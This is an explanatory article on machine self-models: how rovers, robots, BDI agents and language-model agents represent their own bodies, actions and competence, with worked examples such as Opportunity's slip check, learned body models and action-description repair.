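# Machine self-models: how artificial agents represent their own capabilities and beliefs, and what this does for human oversight

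## What it means for a machine to have a model of itself

A machine self-model is a representation that an artificial agent keeps of itself and uses in deciding what to do. An agent here is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a planetary rover, a program that steers a satellite or a chatbot that can search the web. A self-model may describe the agent's body, the effects of its actions, its chances of succeeding at a task, or its beliefs and goals. Research on self-models comes from robotics, logic-based artificial intelligence and, more recently, work on language models. Self-models matter for oversight because people who supervise an autonomous machine need to know what it can and cannot do, and the machine is one possible source of that information.

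On 26 April 2005, the wheels of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity slipped as it drove into a ripple of soft sand. The rover was estimating its position from the turning of its wheels and from sensors that track its orientation. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres of open ground, but the churned-up tracks were only 2 metres long. The wheels dug in more than 10 centimetres deep, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), and freeing the rover took more than five weeks.

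Opportunity already carried software that could have caught the problem. Visual odometry compares stereo images from before and after a short movement, tracks rocks and other features between them, and works out how far the rover really went. But each step took nearly three minutes on the rover's 20 MHz processor, so the drivers on Earth used it sparingly, and they had ordered this drive without it. Afterwards they added a "slip check". The rover would drive at most 5 metres blind, then make a 20-centimetre step under visual odometry and compute

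slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels should have covered).

If the slip exceeded a limit the team had chosen, the rover stopped all driving. Five months later, the check gave a slip of 44.5 per cent against a limit of 40 per cent, and the rover halted 5 metres into a planned 45-metre drive. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) records that the team backed it onto firm rock two Martian days later.

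To detect that it is slipping, a rover needs a prediction of its own motion to compare with the measured motion. To adapt, it would also have to represent what its other manoeuvres would do in its present condition, but on these missions people worked that out. When the right front wheel of Opportunity's twin, Spirit, began to draw more current than the others, the drivers worked out that Spirit could drag that wheel and drive on the other five. To report what went wrong, a rover must also store the result of that comparison between predicted and measured motion in a form it can transmit and its operators can read, such as a slip percentage and the limit it exceeded.

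### Three conditions

A representation is a self-model if it meets three conditions: it is about the agent, the agent uses it to make decisions, and it can be compared with what happens and corrected. This is a working definition, as the field has no standard one. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri described the understanding of machine self-awareness as being at an initial stage in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, their summary of a 2004 meeting of the US defence research agency. The conditions draw on several older ideas.

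In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis argue that a symbol stands for the agent itself because of how it connects to the parts that produce the agent's actions. They imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. It sees oil on the floor and somehow comes to store the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil". Even if it also stores "I am JP-B4" and infers "I am leaking oil", it may not get to the repair shop. If its repair routine finds the named robot, grabs it and tows it in, JP-B4 will look for a robot called "I" and report that it cannot find one. If the name "JP-B4" instead makes the robot drive itself to the shop, "JP-B4 is leaking oil" is enough to get it there, without the word "I".

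The conditions of use and correction come from the idea of causal connection in *Computational reflection* (Maes, 2009), a survey of programs that reason about themselves and can change themselves by doing so. In Maes's example, when a robot arm moves, the data structures that describe it change to match, and when the program changes those structures, the arm moves to the new position. Maes notes that a system connected in this way always has an accurate representation of itself. Most agents can't meet that standard. A program may be able to keep a perfect record of its own memory, but a rover's wheel can wear out without any change in the data that describe it. The working definition therefore requires only that a mismatch can be detected and that the agent or an engineer can repair the model.

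A self-model does not have to be accurate either. *Opportunity Sol 521 Spirit Sol 542* (2010), a blog post from the rover's operations team, describes a drive on which visual odometry produced a couple of false results. The software estimated the slip at 32.5 per cent, above the limit of 30, so Opportunity stopped about 10 metres into a 16-metre drive that it could have continued. The estimate was wrong but was still part of a self-model. The team found the error by looking at the data in the rover's next report.

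### Test cases

A thermostat holds a reading of the room's temperature and uses it to switch the heating on or off. The reading is about the room, so the thermostat has a tiny model of its surroundings but no model of itself.

Battery gauges are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about them. Esterle and Brown (2020), in *I Think Therefore You Are*, define computational self-awareness as a system's ability to learn about and model its own resources, capabilities, goals and interactions, and they count tracking battery level as the simplest kind. Amir and colleagues class it as mere self-monitoring, since the reading need not be available to any general reasoning. A gauge that sends a robot back to its charger counts as a self-model under the three conditions, provided there is some way to find out that the gauge is wrong. It is a very minimal self-model, and having one implies little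 else about the robot.

A robot might leave the factory with a file that lists the length of each limb and the range of each joint. If its control program never reads the file, the file is only documentation and the robot has no self-model, however exact the description. The robot meets the use condition once a planner reads the file to decide whether the arm can reach a cup. It also meets the correction condition if a camera can show that the hand has ended up somewhere other than predicted. Some robots go further and learn the description from their own movements.

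A fault monitor that runs outside the agent fails as a self-model in another way. Suppose a separate computer watches a drone's motors and alerts a technician. The computer has a model of the drone and constantly checks it against events, but the drone doesn't respond to what it finds. The self-model, if there is one, belongs to the larger system of drone, monitor and technician. John McCarthy (2004) observes in *Notes on Self-Awareness* that a person's boundary is the skin, whereas a computer system's boundary may be somewhat arbitrary. So one has to say where the agent ends before asking whether it has a self-model. The answer changes if the monitor's alarms affect the drone's choice of route.

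The last case is a language model whose instructions list its tools. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical units, trained on text to predict what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that carries out the actions it writes down, and their instructions to it usually list the available tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. The list is about the agent and normally affects what it does. But nothing checks the list, so it stays the same if the search engine goes down, which makes it closer to the factory file than to the slip check.

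Recent designs try to supply the missing part. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), every agent starts with the sentence "I am a neutral individual." The language model periodically rewrites this text from the agent's 20 most recent memories and uses the new version in the prompt for the next action. This meets the condition of correction only weakly, because events reach the self-model through the language model's retelling of them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which the self-model includes estimates of competence and the limits of the agent's knowledge. The agent consults the self-model before acting and may update it afterwards only from evidence with a recorded origin. It cannot edit its own permissions. *Sophia* (2025) describes an agent whose self-model records its capabilities. When the agent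 detects a gap in them, it makes that gap a new target for learning.

### World models, self-reports and consciousness

A world model represents the agent's surroundings and predicts what will happen in them. The line between a world model and a self-model is not sharp. Donald Perlis treats an agent's concept of itself as part of its world model. McCarthy, in his 2004 notes, calls self-awareness continuous with other awareness, and gives the example that being hot and the room's being hot are similar facts. Slip belongs to both models because it depends on the wheel and on the sand. The distinction matters when deciding what to change. If slip is high on one ripple and normal everywhere else, the rover should revise its map. If it is high on every surface, the fault is probably in the rover, and changing the map won't help.

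A self-report is a statement that an agent makes about itself, and it may or may not come from a self-model. For example, a language routine could turn every stored sentence about the robot JP-B4 into a fluent sentence with "I", but that fluency would not show which symbols guide the robot. The gap between self-report and self-model is wider in language models, which learn from enormous quantities of human first-person writing. *Self-awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, a post on an AI safety research forum, separates knowing facts about oneself, such as how one's training worked, from introspection, which it describes as some direct access to information about oneself. A model could learn the facts from documents about itself, so experiments are needed to find out whether it also has direct access.

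None of this requires consciousness in the sense of felt experience. Anderson and Perlis say explicitly that their problem is how to cast information in first-personal form, which arises equally for a robot with no inner life. The older literature can mislead because it uses the word "conscious" freely. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, calls a program conscious of itself when it has certain facts about its own mental processes, and he thought that robots could match human behaviour without qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Perlis disagrees, arguing that subjective consciousness is an aspect of intelligence, tied to an agent's ability to notice its errors as its own. Researchers can study whether a self-model works without settling which of them is right.

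### What a self-model can contain

In *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2020), computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher set out ten questions about an autonomous system, including what it is doing and why, what it can do, how well it is functioning, and whether it acts legally and ethically. These questions are useful for sorting the contents of self-models because answering different questions requires different information.

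To answer "What are you doing, and why?", an agent needs a record of its present goals and of the beliefs that led it to act on them. To answer "What can you do?", it needs a model of its actions, including the conditions each one requires and the changes it should bring about. "How well are you functioning?" covers both the state of the agent's body, such as whether the motors run and the sensors agree, and its competence, meaning how well it can perform a given task in given conditions. A rover in perfect repair may still have almost no chance of climbing a particular dune. The agent has no separate store of information for the legal and ethical questions. It must answer them by combining rules from outside with what it represents about its goals and the likely effects of its actions, so an error in either makes the answer unreliable.

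That gives four kinds of content, namely body, actions, competence and beliefs (with goals and intentions included among the last). For the beliefs there is a much older and more detailed list. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, was reviewing a book in which the physicist Roger Penrose argued that computers cannot have awareness. McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied with what a robot would need to observe about itself:

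- its body, including the position of its limbs and the state of its power supply
- whether it knows a given thing, such as someone's telephone number, or has a way to get it
- a journal of past events, its own beliefs and observations among them
- the structure of its goals
- its intentions, which let it disregard possibilities they rule out
- how it arrived at its current beliefs, so that it can revise them when new information comes in
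- enough about its beliefs to answer "Why don't I believe P?"
- its entire mental state up to the present, as an object that it can think about
- which goals it can achieve now, and what choices of action it has

Most of this concerns the mind, and little concerns the body. Competence barely appears. The last item covers which goals are achievable, but not how likely the machine is to achieve them. The 2004 notes go a little further by including a yes-or-no estimate of the machine's own reliability, a formula for a machine that knows its battery could run low without its being aware of it, perhaps because a sensor is broken.

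McCarthy's list in *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997) includes a remark about goals that applies to the whole list. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals and work through it from the top. For the program to know its goals, he wrote, the stack must be "observable and not merely obeyable". KRAKEN, a program that questioned people in order to extend a large database of common-sense knowledge, shows why this matters. According to Amir and colleagues, its early versions had no representation of why they were asking a question, so they could not choose the best one or detect that they might be annoying the user. Its developers then stored a formal record of the whole conversation where the program could reason about it.

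### Where the self-model sits in different agents

How easily people can find and read a self-model depends on how the agent makes its decisions. Three designs matter most.

A BDI agent computes its decisions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018), beliefs are the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment, and may be incomplete or wrong; desires are its long-term goals; and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, which determine how the agent acts on its beliefs and goals. A rover's plan might be "if I intend to reach the outcrop and believe that slip is above 40 per cent, stop and send a report". Because all of this is explicit, engineers can apply model checking, an automatic test of whether every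 possible run of a program, or of a model of it, satisfies a formal requirement. Dennis and colleagues check □B¬bad, which says that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They do not try to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, because this would need a model of the whole world. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects, so a rover whose program passed the check can still bury its wheels if its belief about slip is false.

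Other agents follow a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Designers often derive the policy from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward or penalty for each step. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose a rover is at the edge of a sand ripple, and its model assigns a 0.95 probability to getting across if it drives forward. The best policy may well be to drive, and to drive again after a failure. If the true probability is 0.05, the policy stays the same until something corrects the number. The 0.95 combines the effects of the wheels' grip and the sand's looseness. To give such an agent a self-model, the designer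 has to add the agent's own condition to the state, for instance "right front wheel failing", so that the probabilities can depend on it.

A language model computes its output from activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces as it processes a text. These may carry information about the model itself, such as whether it is likely to know an answer. If this information affects the output, the model has an implicit self-model. It isn't written down in code or text, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour or by measuring the activations.

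An explicit self-model, by contrast, is one that people can read and the agent can use in its general reasoning. The workshop report illustrates the benefit with an example from McCarthy. A fish swims very well, but it cannot review its last swim while resting in order to do better next time, and it cannot take advice from a more experienced fish. Whatever guides its swimming can be used only for swimming. However, explicit models contain only what someone thought to write down or gave the agent a way to record, while a network can pick up regularities in its own behaviour that no engineer has described.

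Language-model agents with a written self-description combine text that anyone can read with an opaque network that acts on it. This makes them hard to judge, because even a clear and accurate description may have little influence on what the agent does. Testing that influence requires changing the text, for instance by deleting a tool from the description and seeing whether the agent still tries to use it.

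## How robots learn models of their own bodies

The body is the easiest part of a self-model to check, because engineers can measure a leg and compare it with the model. Engineers usually write this model themselves, specifying the length of each part and the position of each joint. The description becomes inaccurate when a part bends, wears or breaks off. Over the past twenty years, researchers have built robots that work out the description from their own movements and revise it after damage.

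### Fifteen guesses about one body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a four-legged robot whose program had no description of how its parts fitted together. The robot had eight motorised joints, a sensor in each joint and two tilt sensors. The program assumed that the body consisted of eight limbs lying in a plane, but these could form a chain, a star or any other branching shape. It worked as follows:

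1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate models. Each is a small physics simulation of a possible body, and the search keeps altering the candidates so that their simulated tilts come closer to the recorded ones.
3. The program looks for a new movement on which the 15 candidates disagree most about the tilt that will follow.
4. The robot makes that movement, the program refits the candidates to all the data so far, and the cycle repeats until the robot has made 16 movements.
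5. The program takes the most accurate candidate and searches inside it for a sequence of joint movements that carries the simulated body forward. The robot then walks with that sequence.

The third step reduces the number of movements the program needs. Suppose that some candidates have a certain limb at the front and others have it at the back. If they all predict the same tilt when the limb swings, the program can't learn where the limb is by swinging it. It needs a movement for which the two groups predict opposite tilts, so that the result will count against one of them.

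To test whether this choice of movements matters, the team compared the full method with two simpler variants. One made 16 random movements first and then did all the modelling. The other alternated between moving and modelling, as the full method does, but picked each movement at random. The team ran each variant 30 times, with 16 physical movements and about 250,000 internal simulations per run. They then shortened one of the robot's legs and ran each variant another 30 times.

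| | Random movements, modelling at the end | Random movement in each cycle | Movement chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With 30 runs per variant, the difference between 13 successes and 8 could be due to chance. The differences in mean error are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Alternating between moving and modelling helped little by itself, so the gain came from choosing the movements well. The best variant still got the arrangement of limbs wrong in 17 of 30 runs.

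The damage test was easier in one respect, because the program started from the best model of the intact robot, kept the arrangement of limbs fixed, and only had to find new lengths. The remaining part of the leg was 9.7 centimetres long, so an error of 2.17 centimetres was more than a fifth of its true length.

The best model was accurate enough for walking. Before the damage, the team used it to search for a gait 30 times and tested each result on the real robot. These gaits mostly carried the robot forward, while 30 random movement patterns did not. The distances differed from the model's predictions, which the team attributed mainly to friction and to symmetrical postures, from which it is hard to predict how the body will move next. After the damage, the revised model produced a different gait that kept the robot moving forward.

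### Disagreement as a sign of error

A robot in the field cannot compute the true error of its body model, because it has no correct description of its body to compare the model with, but it can compute how much its candidate models disagree. Across the 30 runs of the full method before damage, the Cornell team found a rank correlation of 0.425 between this disagreement and the true error. A value of 1 would mean that both measures put the runs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in 50 times.

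The robot can therefore estimate how wrong its self-model is without anyone measuring its body. The team used this estimate to choose a model for walking, taking the best model from the run whose candidates agreed most.

A correlation of 0.425 is only moderate, and many runs did not fit the trend. Candidates can also agree because they share a mistake. All 15 assumed a flat arrangement of eight limbs, so they might agree closely on a wrong answer if the robot's body fell outside that range. High disagreement is a good reason to distrust the model, but low disagreement is weaker evidence that it is right. Neither figure gives the robot's chance of succeeding at a task, which also depends on the task and the surroundings.

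### Learning a body from pictures

Later systems replaced the simulated limbs with neural networks that learn the shape of the whole body. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict how far a point (x, y, z) would be from a robot arm's surface if the arm's joints were at given angles. The network outputs a signed distance, which is zero on the surface and has opposite signs inside and outside the arm.

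Five depth cameras recorded the arm as it moved at random. The team collected 7,888 poses in roughly 17 hours, at about eight seconds each. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the arm's workspace. To plan a path around an obstacle, a program uses the network to check points on the obstacle and rejects any pose in which the arm would touch them. In simulation, the planner produced 95 paths for 100 targets, and 92 of them were free of collisions.

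The same model can diagnose some kinds of damage. If the difference between the arm's actual and predicted shapes is much larger than before, something has changed. The program then searches for the joint angles that best explain the shape the cameras see. When the researchers unplugged one motor, the inferred angle of that joint stayed at about 90 degrees whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape itself must have changed. Fifty new examples and about eight minutes of further training updated the model. The method assumes that only one of these two faults is present, so the diagnosis could be wrong if both occur at once or if the fault is a different one.

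A rig of five depth cameras is hard to take into the field. In February 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson published a method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that learns from the video of a single camera. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) describes the method's three networks. One takes in a point in space, another takes in the joint angles, and the third combines their results to predict whether the body fills that point. From many such predictions, the program draws the silhouette that the camera should record. Training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the real one, so nobody has to label any images. To test the method, Rezvani and colleagues built a four-jointed arm and used 12,000 images of it, 10,000 of them for training. They shrank the images to 100 by 100 pixels to match the original work.

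Damage shows up as a mismatch between the predicted and observed silhouettes. If a link bends, the joint sensors give the same readings as before, but part of the arm appears outside the predicted outline. The robot can then retrain the model on new images of its changed body.

This only works if the difference comes from the body, not the camera. Rezvani and colleagues reran the published code on the original data and on their own arm, adding blur, stray black and white pixels, or random variation in brightness. The error was around 0.006 with clean images, and each kind of noise raised it three- to fivefold. That made the model less accurate than looking up the most similar stored pose, which had an error of 0.010 on clean images. Filters brought the error back to nearly its original level, but each filter suits one kind of noise, and real cameras may produce several at once.

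The original method also struggles with cluttered backgrounds, because it finds the arm by its colour against a white background. Rezvani and colleagues measured how well the outline it found overlapped with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.16 in front of colourful leaves and 0.25 in an ordinary laboratory. A network trained to recognise the robot raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.67. A robot that relied on the original method could mistake a change of background for a change in the shape of its arm.

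Cameras also make it possible to model bodies that have no built-in sensors. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a soft robotic hand of this kind, which a vision system controls using camera images of its movements.

### Finding its own body in a crowd

All of these systems assume that the only moving body in view is the robot's own. But a humanoid in a workshop will also see people, and perhaps other robots of the same make. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid with 29 joints to pick out its own body without telling it which one that was.

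The method relies on timing. The robot's joint readings match one of the bodies in a picture taken at the same moment, but are unlikely to match any body in a picture from another moment. The network learns to score the right picture above the others, which it can do reliably only by attending to the body whose movements match the joint readings. It chose correctly in 99.7 per cent of real scenes with a person and 99.5 per cent of simulated scenes with an identical robot. The second result matters more because the network could not tell the identical robots apart by appearance. Given the same pictures and joint angles, two leading commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 43 and 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

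The selected outlines then serve as training data for a three-dimensional body model. To test how much errors at the first stage matter, the team replaced some of the robot's outlines with those of the other body. The overlap between the predicted and the true body was 0.90 when every outline was correct, 0.77 when 80 per cent were correct, and 0.52 when 60 per cent were correct. The model began to include false body parts where the other robot had stood. A planner using such a model could reject safe movements because it treats that space as occupied by the robot's own arm.

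With correct outlines, the model was good enough for simple tasks. The real robot brought its hand within 10 centimetres of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, and it reached through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. Each test offered a choice between exactly two bodies, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a crowded room. The model also covers only shape, not weight or balance, and the researchers had to hold the robot up when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

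### Recovering without a diagnosis

Working out what is broken takes time, and a robot may be able to recover without it. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, gave a six-legged robot a hand-built simulation of its intact body and never updated it. After damage, their program searches the simulation for fast gaits and from time to time tries one on the robot for three seconds. It then computes

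mismatch = |distance the simulation predicted − distance the robot measured|.

A second model learns from these trials to predict how much an untried gait's performance will differ between the simulation and the robot, based on when each foot touches the ground. If a leg is missing, gaits that depend on it do much worse on the robot than in the simulation. Without ever identifying the missing leg, the program moves its search towards gaits that work about equally well in both, such as those that would have kept that leg in the air anyway.

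The intact robot's standard gait covered 78 centimetres in three seconds. After each of five kinds of damage, ranging from an unpowered leg to two missing legs, the same gait covered at most 26 centimetres. T-Resilience found replacement gaits that typically covered 30 to 65 centimetres, using 25 trials and about 20 minutes in total. The researchers also ran their own version of the Cornell method on the intact robot and three of the damaged ones. That method took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait for any damaged robot.

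This is a serious objection to diagnosing damage first, but the comparison has limits. There were five runs per case, and the Cornell method was tested on a more complicated body than the one its inventors had used. It also did badly on the intact robot, which had no damage to diagnose. Koos and colleagues attributed that failure mostly to gaits that worked in the simulation but not on the ground. T-Resilience includes a way to avoid such gaits, which their version of the Cornell method lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effects of diagnosing damage first from those of relying too much on a simulation.

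T-Resilience also depends on a self-model, a fixed simulation that lets it search through thousands of gaits without moving the robot. T-Resilience in effect corrects this model by learning where its predictions fail. The simulation also protects against bad sensor readings. In the same experiments, a simpler method sometimes chose gaits that made the robot's position tracking overestimate how far it had moved. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the reported distance didn't match the simulation's prediction.

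T-Resilience worked poorly when the robot lost a hind leg. About half of the trial gaits tipped the robot over and yielded no usable data, and the results were not clearly better than those of a simple local search. Koos and colleagues suggest that after such severe damage the robot should update its self-model before applying T-Resilience.

The two approaches give the robot's operators different information. T-Resilience produces a gait and a record of which gaits to avoid, but a technician can't tell from either what to repair, whereas the arm with five cameras could generate a message such as "the second joint motor is broken".

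A robot can also use a repaired model for purposes other than its current task. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods which adapt only the robot's control don't help with sensing. The robot in that paper has a soft wrist made of plastic lattice tubes, and a network estimates the forces on the wrist from how the tubes deform. A cut or burn changes a tube's stiffness, which makes the estimates wrong.

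Before any damage occurs, the team prepares 30 representative damage states and a force prediction for each. After damage, the program compares the 30 predictions with a short series of known forces and finds the weighted sum that fits best. For a single tube the whole process takes 37 seconds, most of it spent collecting data. The Cornell robot's program narrows its candidates to one, but this program blends its predictions, so the weights needn't correspond to any particular cut.

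In a test on a robot arm, the undamaged wrist kept contact with a curved surface for 85 per cent of the path. The researchers then burned one tube and cut another. Without adaptation, the damaged arm lost contact before the end of the path. Adaptation restored contact to 85 per cent of the path, averaged over three trials. Adaptation is also needed after repairs, because gluing a cut tube left it about 9 per cent stiffer or less stiff than it was originally.

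### Whether people can check the model

The Cornell team used explicit simulations because people can look at a simulated body and see whether it has the right number of legs in the right places. The team warned that checking whether a neural network model was correct would be difficult.

Chen and colleagues' network can draw the whole arm in about 2.4 seconds, so an engineer can compare the drawing with the real arm and see which section is wrong, or whether retraining has fixed it. But a drawing shows only the arm's shape in one pose. It doesn't show where the joint axes are (the lines about which the parts turn), and a small error in their position can send the hand to the wrong place.

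*Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) makes those axes explicit. The robot moves one joint at a time while a camera tracks a marker on its hand. The marker's path then depends only on the axis of the moving joint, so the program can calculate that axis directly. To find the position of any part, the program rotates the part about each axis in order along the arm, using the angle measured by each joint's sensor. An engineer can read every axis as a direction and a point in space. However, the program relies on people to tell it which joint is attached to which.

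On a real six-jointed arm, the learned model predicted the position of the hand with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for the manufacturer's model calibrated with the same measurements. The learned model was closer in 13 of 15 poses. The manufacturer's model was more accurate for reaching, with a median miss of 4.8 millimetres, compared with 6.0 for the learned model, on the 12 targets that both could handle. The two models used different programs to calculate the joint angles, which may explain part of the reversal. The sample was also small, with only 15 poses of one arm.

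Chen and Tan's most useful result for checking self-models comes from a simulated arm. They built two models that differed only in their joint axes, which one model got from images alone and the other from tracking the hand. The two models drew about equally good pictures, and which one scored better depended on whether the background was white or black. But the image-based model misplaced the hand by an average of 34.2 millimetres, compared with 2.5 for the other. Each model also calculated joint angles that it predicted would bring the hand within about 0.03 millimetres of a target. When the arm carried out these commands, the hand missed by an average of 7.6 millimetres with the image-based model and 2.3 with the other.

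So a model can look right and be consistent with its own calculations while being wrong about where the hand will go. Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model used for control needs to be checked against outside measurements of the robot's motion. Comparing models, as the Cornell robot did, could at least show where such a check is needed. Given the size of their errors, the two models must have placed the hand more than 30 millimetres apart on average. A program could have detected that gap without outside measurements, but it could not have determined which model was right.

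## How an agent models its actions and revises the model when they fail

A body model predicts where a robot's parts will be. To plan a task, an agent also needs to know what each of its actions requires and changes. Engineers usually write this information into the agent's program in advance, and it can go out of date, like a body model. If a rockfall blocks a path or a wheel weakens, the command to drive to the next waypoint may no longer bring the robot there. Computer scientists at Liverpool and Manchester have built agents that detect such changes, rewrite their record of what the action does, and repair their plans.

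### What an action description contains

An action description has the form

{preconditions} action {changes in belief}.

The preconditions are statements that must be true for the action to work. The changes are the beliefs that the agent should add (+) or remove (−) afterwards. For a robot that patrols numbered waypoints, the drive from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 is

{at(0)} move(0,1) {−at(0), +at(1)}.

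The robot must start at waypoint 0. Afterwards, it should no longer believe it is there and should believe it is at waypoint 1.

This format goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Such a planner receives a starting state, a goal and a list of action descriptions. It searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues standardised these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a 2003 version added actions that take time. In classical planning, people write the descriptions and the planner cannot change them.

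Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, proposed that the agent maintain the descriptions itself. Its self-model would store information about everything the system can do, with PDDL-style action descriptions as a central part. The agent would compare each running action with its description and update the description after repeated failures. In their example, a Mars rover has to collect a rock at one waypoint and analyse it at another. If the path is blocked, the rover first looks for another route and learns a new description only if that doesn't work. If it gets round the blockage but arrives late, only the expected time needs to change.

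For a BDI agent, this means using action descriptions in an unusual way. The programmer writes plans on the assumption that their actions will work, and some BDI languages express these assumptions as action descriptions. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2023) points out that many of these languages use the descriptions to update the agent's beliefs directly. For example, when move(0,1) ends, the program deletes at(0) and adds at(1) without checking the sensors. Such an agent can't correct the description, because the description overwrites the belief that could have exposed the mistake. In Gwendolen, the BDI language the group uses, the agent compares its perceptions after the action with the description and records a failure if the predicted changes have not happened.

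Like wheel slip, a failed move may be caused by the robot or by its surroundings, and the 2023 program can't tell which. It keeps a separate description for every pair of waypoints, so a robot with a weak wheel would have to fail repeatedly on each path. Stringer and colleagues list general descriptions, of the form move(X,Y), as future work.

### When an action counts as failed

Driving down a hallway takes time and can end in several ways. In 2014 Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher suggested giving each action explicit conditions for success, failure and abort. Stringer (2025), in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis at Manchester, turned this into working rules. The notation is

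a : (φs, φf, φa),

where a is the action and the three symbols stand for the success, failure and abort conditions.

In the thesis's example, an inspection robot has to drive to a fire exit and photograph it, so that a person can check that the exit is clear. When the hallway is crowded, the robot's obstacle avoidance sometimes carries it to the entrance at the opposite end. While the robot drives, the agent suspends this task and can work on others. It returns to the task when one of three things happens:

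- The robot reaches the fire exit. The agent logs a success and takes the photograph.
- The robot ends up at the entrance. The agent logs a failure and tries the drive again.
- Five minutes pass. The agent stops the drive, logs an abort and does not try again.

Abort conditions are meant for situations where another attempt could be unsafe. Failure conditions need careful wording. Stringer's formula gives the failure condition as "not at the fire exit", but that is true from the moment the robot sets off, so the agent would record a failure immediately. The worked example avoids this by checking for failure only once the robot reaches the entrance.

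A single failure may be an accident, so Stringer and colleagues' 2020 proposal gives every action a life-cycle. An action starts as functional, becomes suspect when it begins to fail, and becomes deprecated after repeated failures. The 2023 program acts only when an action becomes deprecated. Designers give each action a failure threshold, the number of recent failures they are willing to tolerate. They set it separately for each action because some actions often fail for reasons unrelated to the action itself. The agent would rewrite a description after any mishap if the threshold were one, and would keep using a description that had long been wrong if the threshold were very high.

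### A patrol with a blocked path

Stringer and colleagues illustrate the whole method with a robot that visits waypoints 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to 0. If the robot has the goal of being at waypoint 1 and believes it is at waypoint 0, its plan is to execute move(0,1) and then adopt the goal of being at waypoint 2.

After each action, the agent records in an action log the action's name, the change in the agent's beliefs, and the outcome. The log has a fixed length, so once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

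An obstacle now appears between waypoints 0 and 1. The robot's avoidance system steers around it, and the robot ends up at waypoint 3. The paper also gives a second version, in which sand and debris pile up after two such detours and the robot can only return to waypoint 0. The two logs look like this:

| Attempt at move(0,1) | First log | Second log | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −at(0), +at(1): success | −at(0), +at(1): success | none |
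| 2 | −at(0), +at(3): failure | −at(0), +at(3): failure | 1 |
| 3 | −at(0), +at(3): failure | −at(0), +at(3): failure | 2 |
| 4 | −at(0), +at(3): failure | no change: failure | 3 |
| 5 | −at(0), +at(3): failure | no change: failure | 4 |

The failure threshold in the example is four, so the agent deprecates the action after the fifth attempt. The paper's formal definition requires failures to exceed the threshold, but the example and the program act as soon as failures reach it. This difference matters when the log is short. In a log with five places, failures can exceed a threshold of four only if every entry is a failure, and they can never exceed five.

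The agent then chooses a new effect for the action:

1. It collects the failed attempts from the log, starting with the oldest.
2. It gives them the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that recent attempts count for more.
3. It adds up the weights of attempts that produced exactly the same change in beliefs.
4. It adopts the change with the highest total.

In the first log, all four failures have the same outcome, and the new description is {at(0)} move(0,1) {−at(0), +at(3)}. In the second log, arriving at waypoint 3 has a total weight of 1 + 2 = 3 and staying put has 3 + 4 = 7, so the new description gives the action no effect. The weights let the agent adapt as an obstacle worsens, but one odd result can't override three earlier matching ones, because the latest of four failures has a weight of 4 and the three before it have a total of 6.

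Next, the agent repairs its plans with a method that Rafael Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher published in 2019. It turns the old description of the failed action into a small planning problem, with the preconditions as the starting state and the old effects as the goal. A planner searches for other actions that reach the goal, and the agent substitutes them for the failed action in every plan that uses it. The original method relied on something else to detect the failure, and it left the failed action out of the search. Stringer and colleagues keep the action available to the planner, with its new description.

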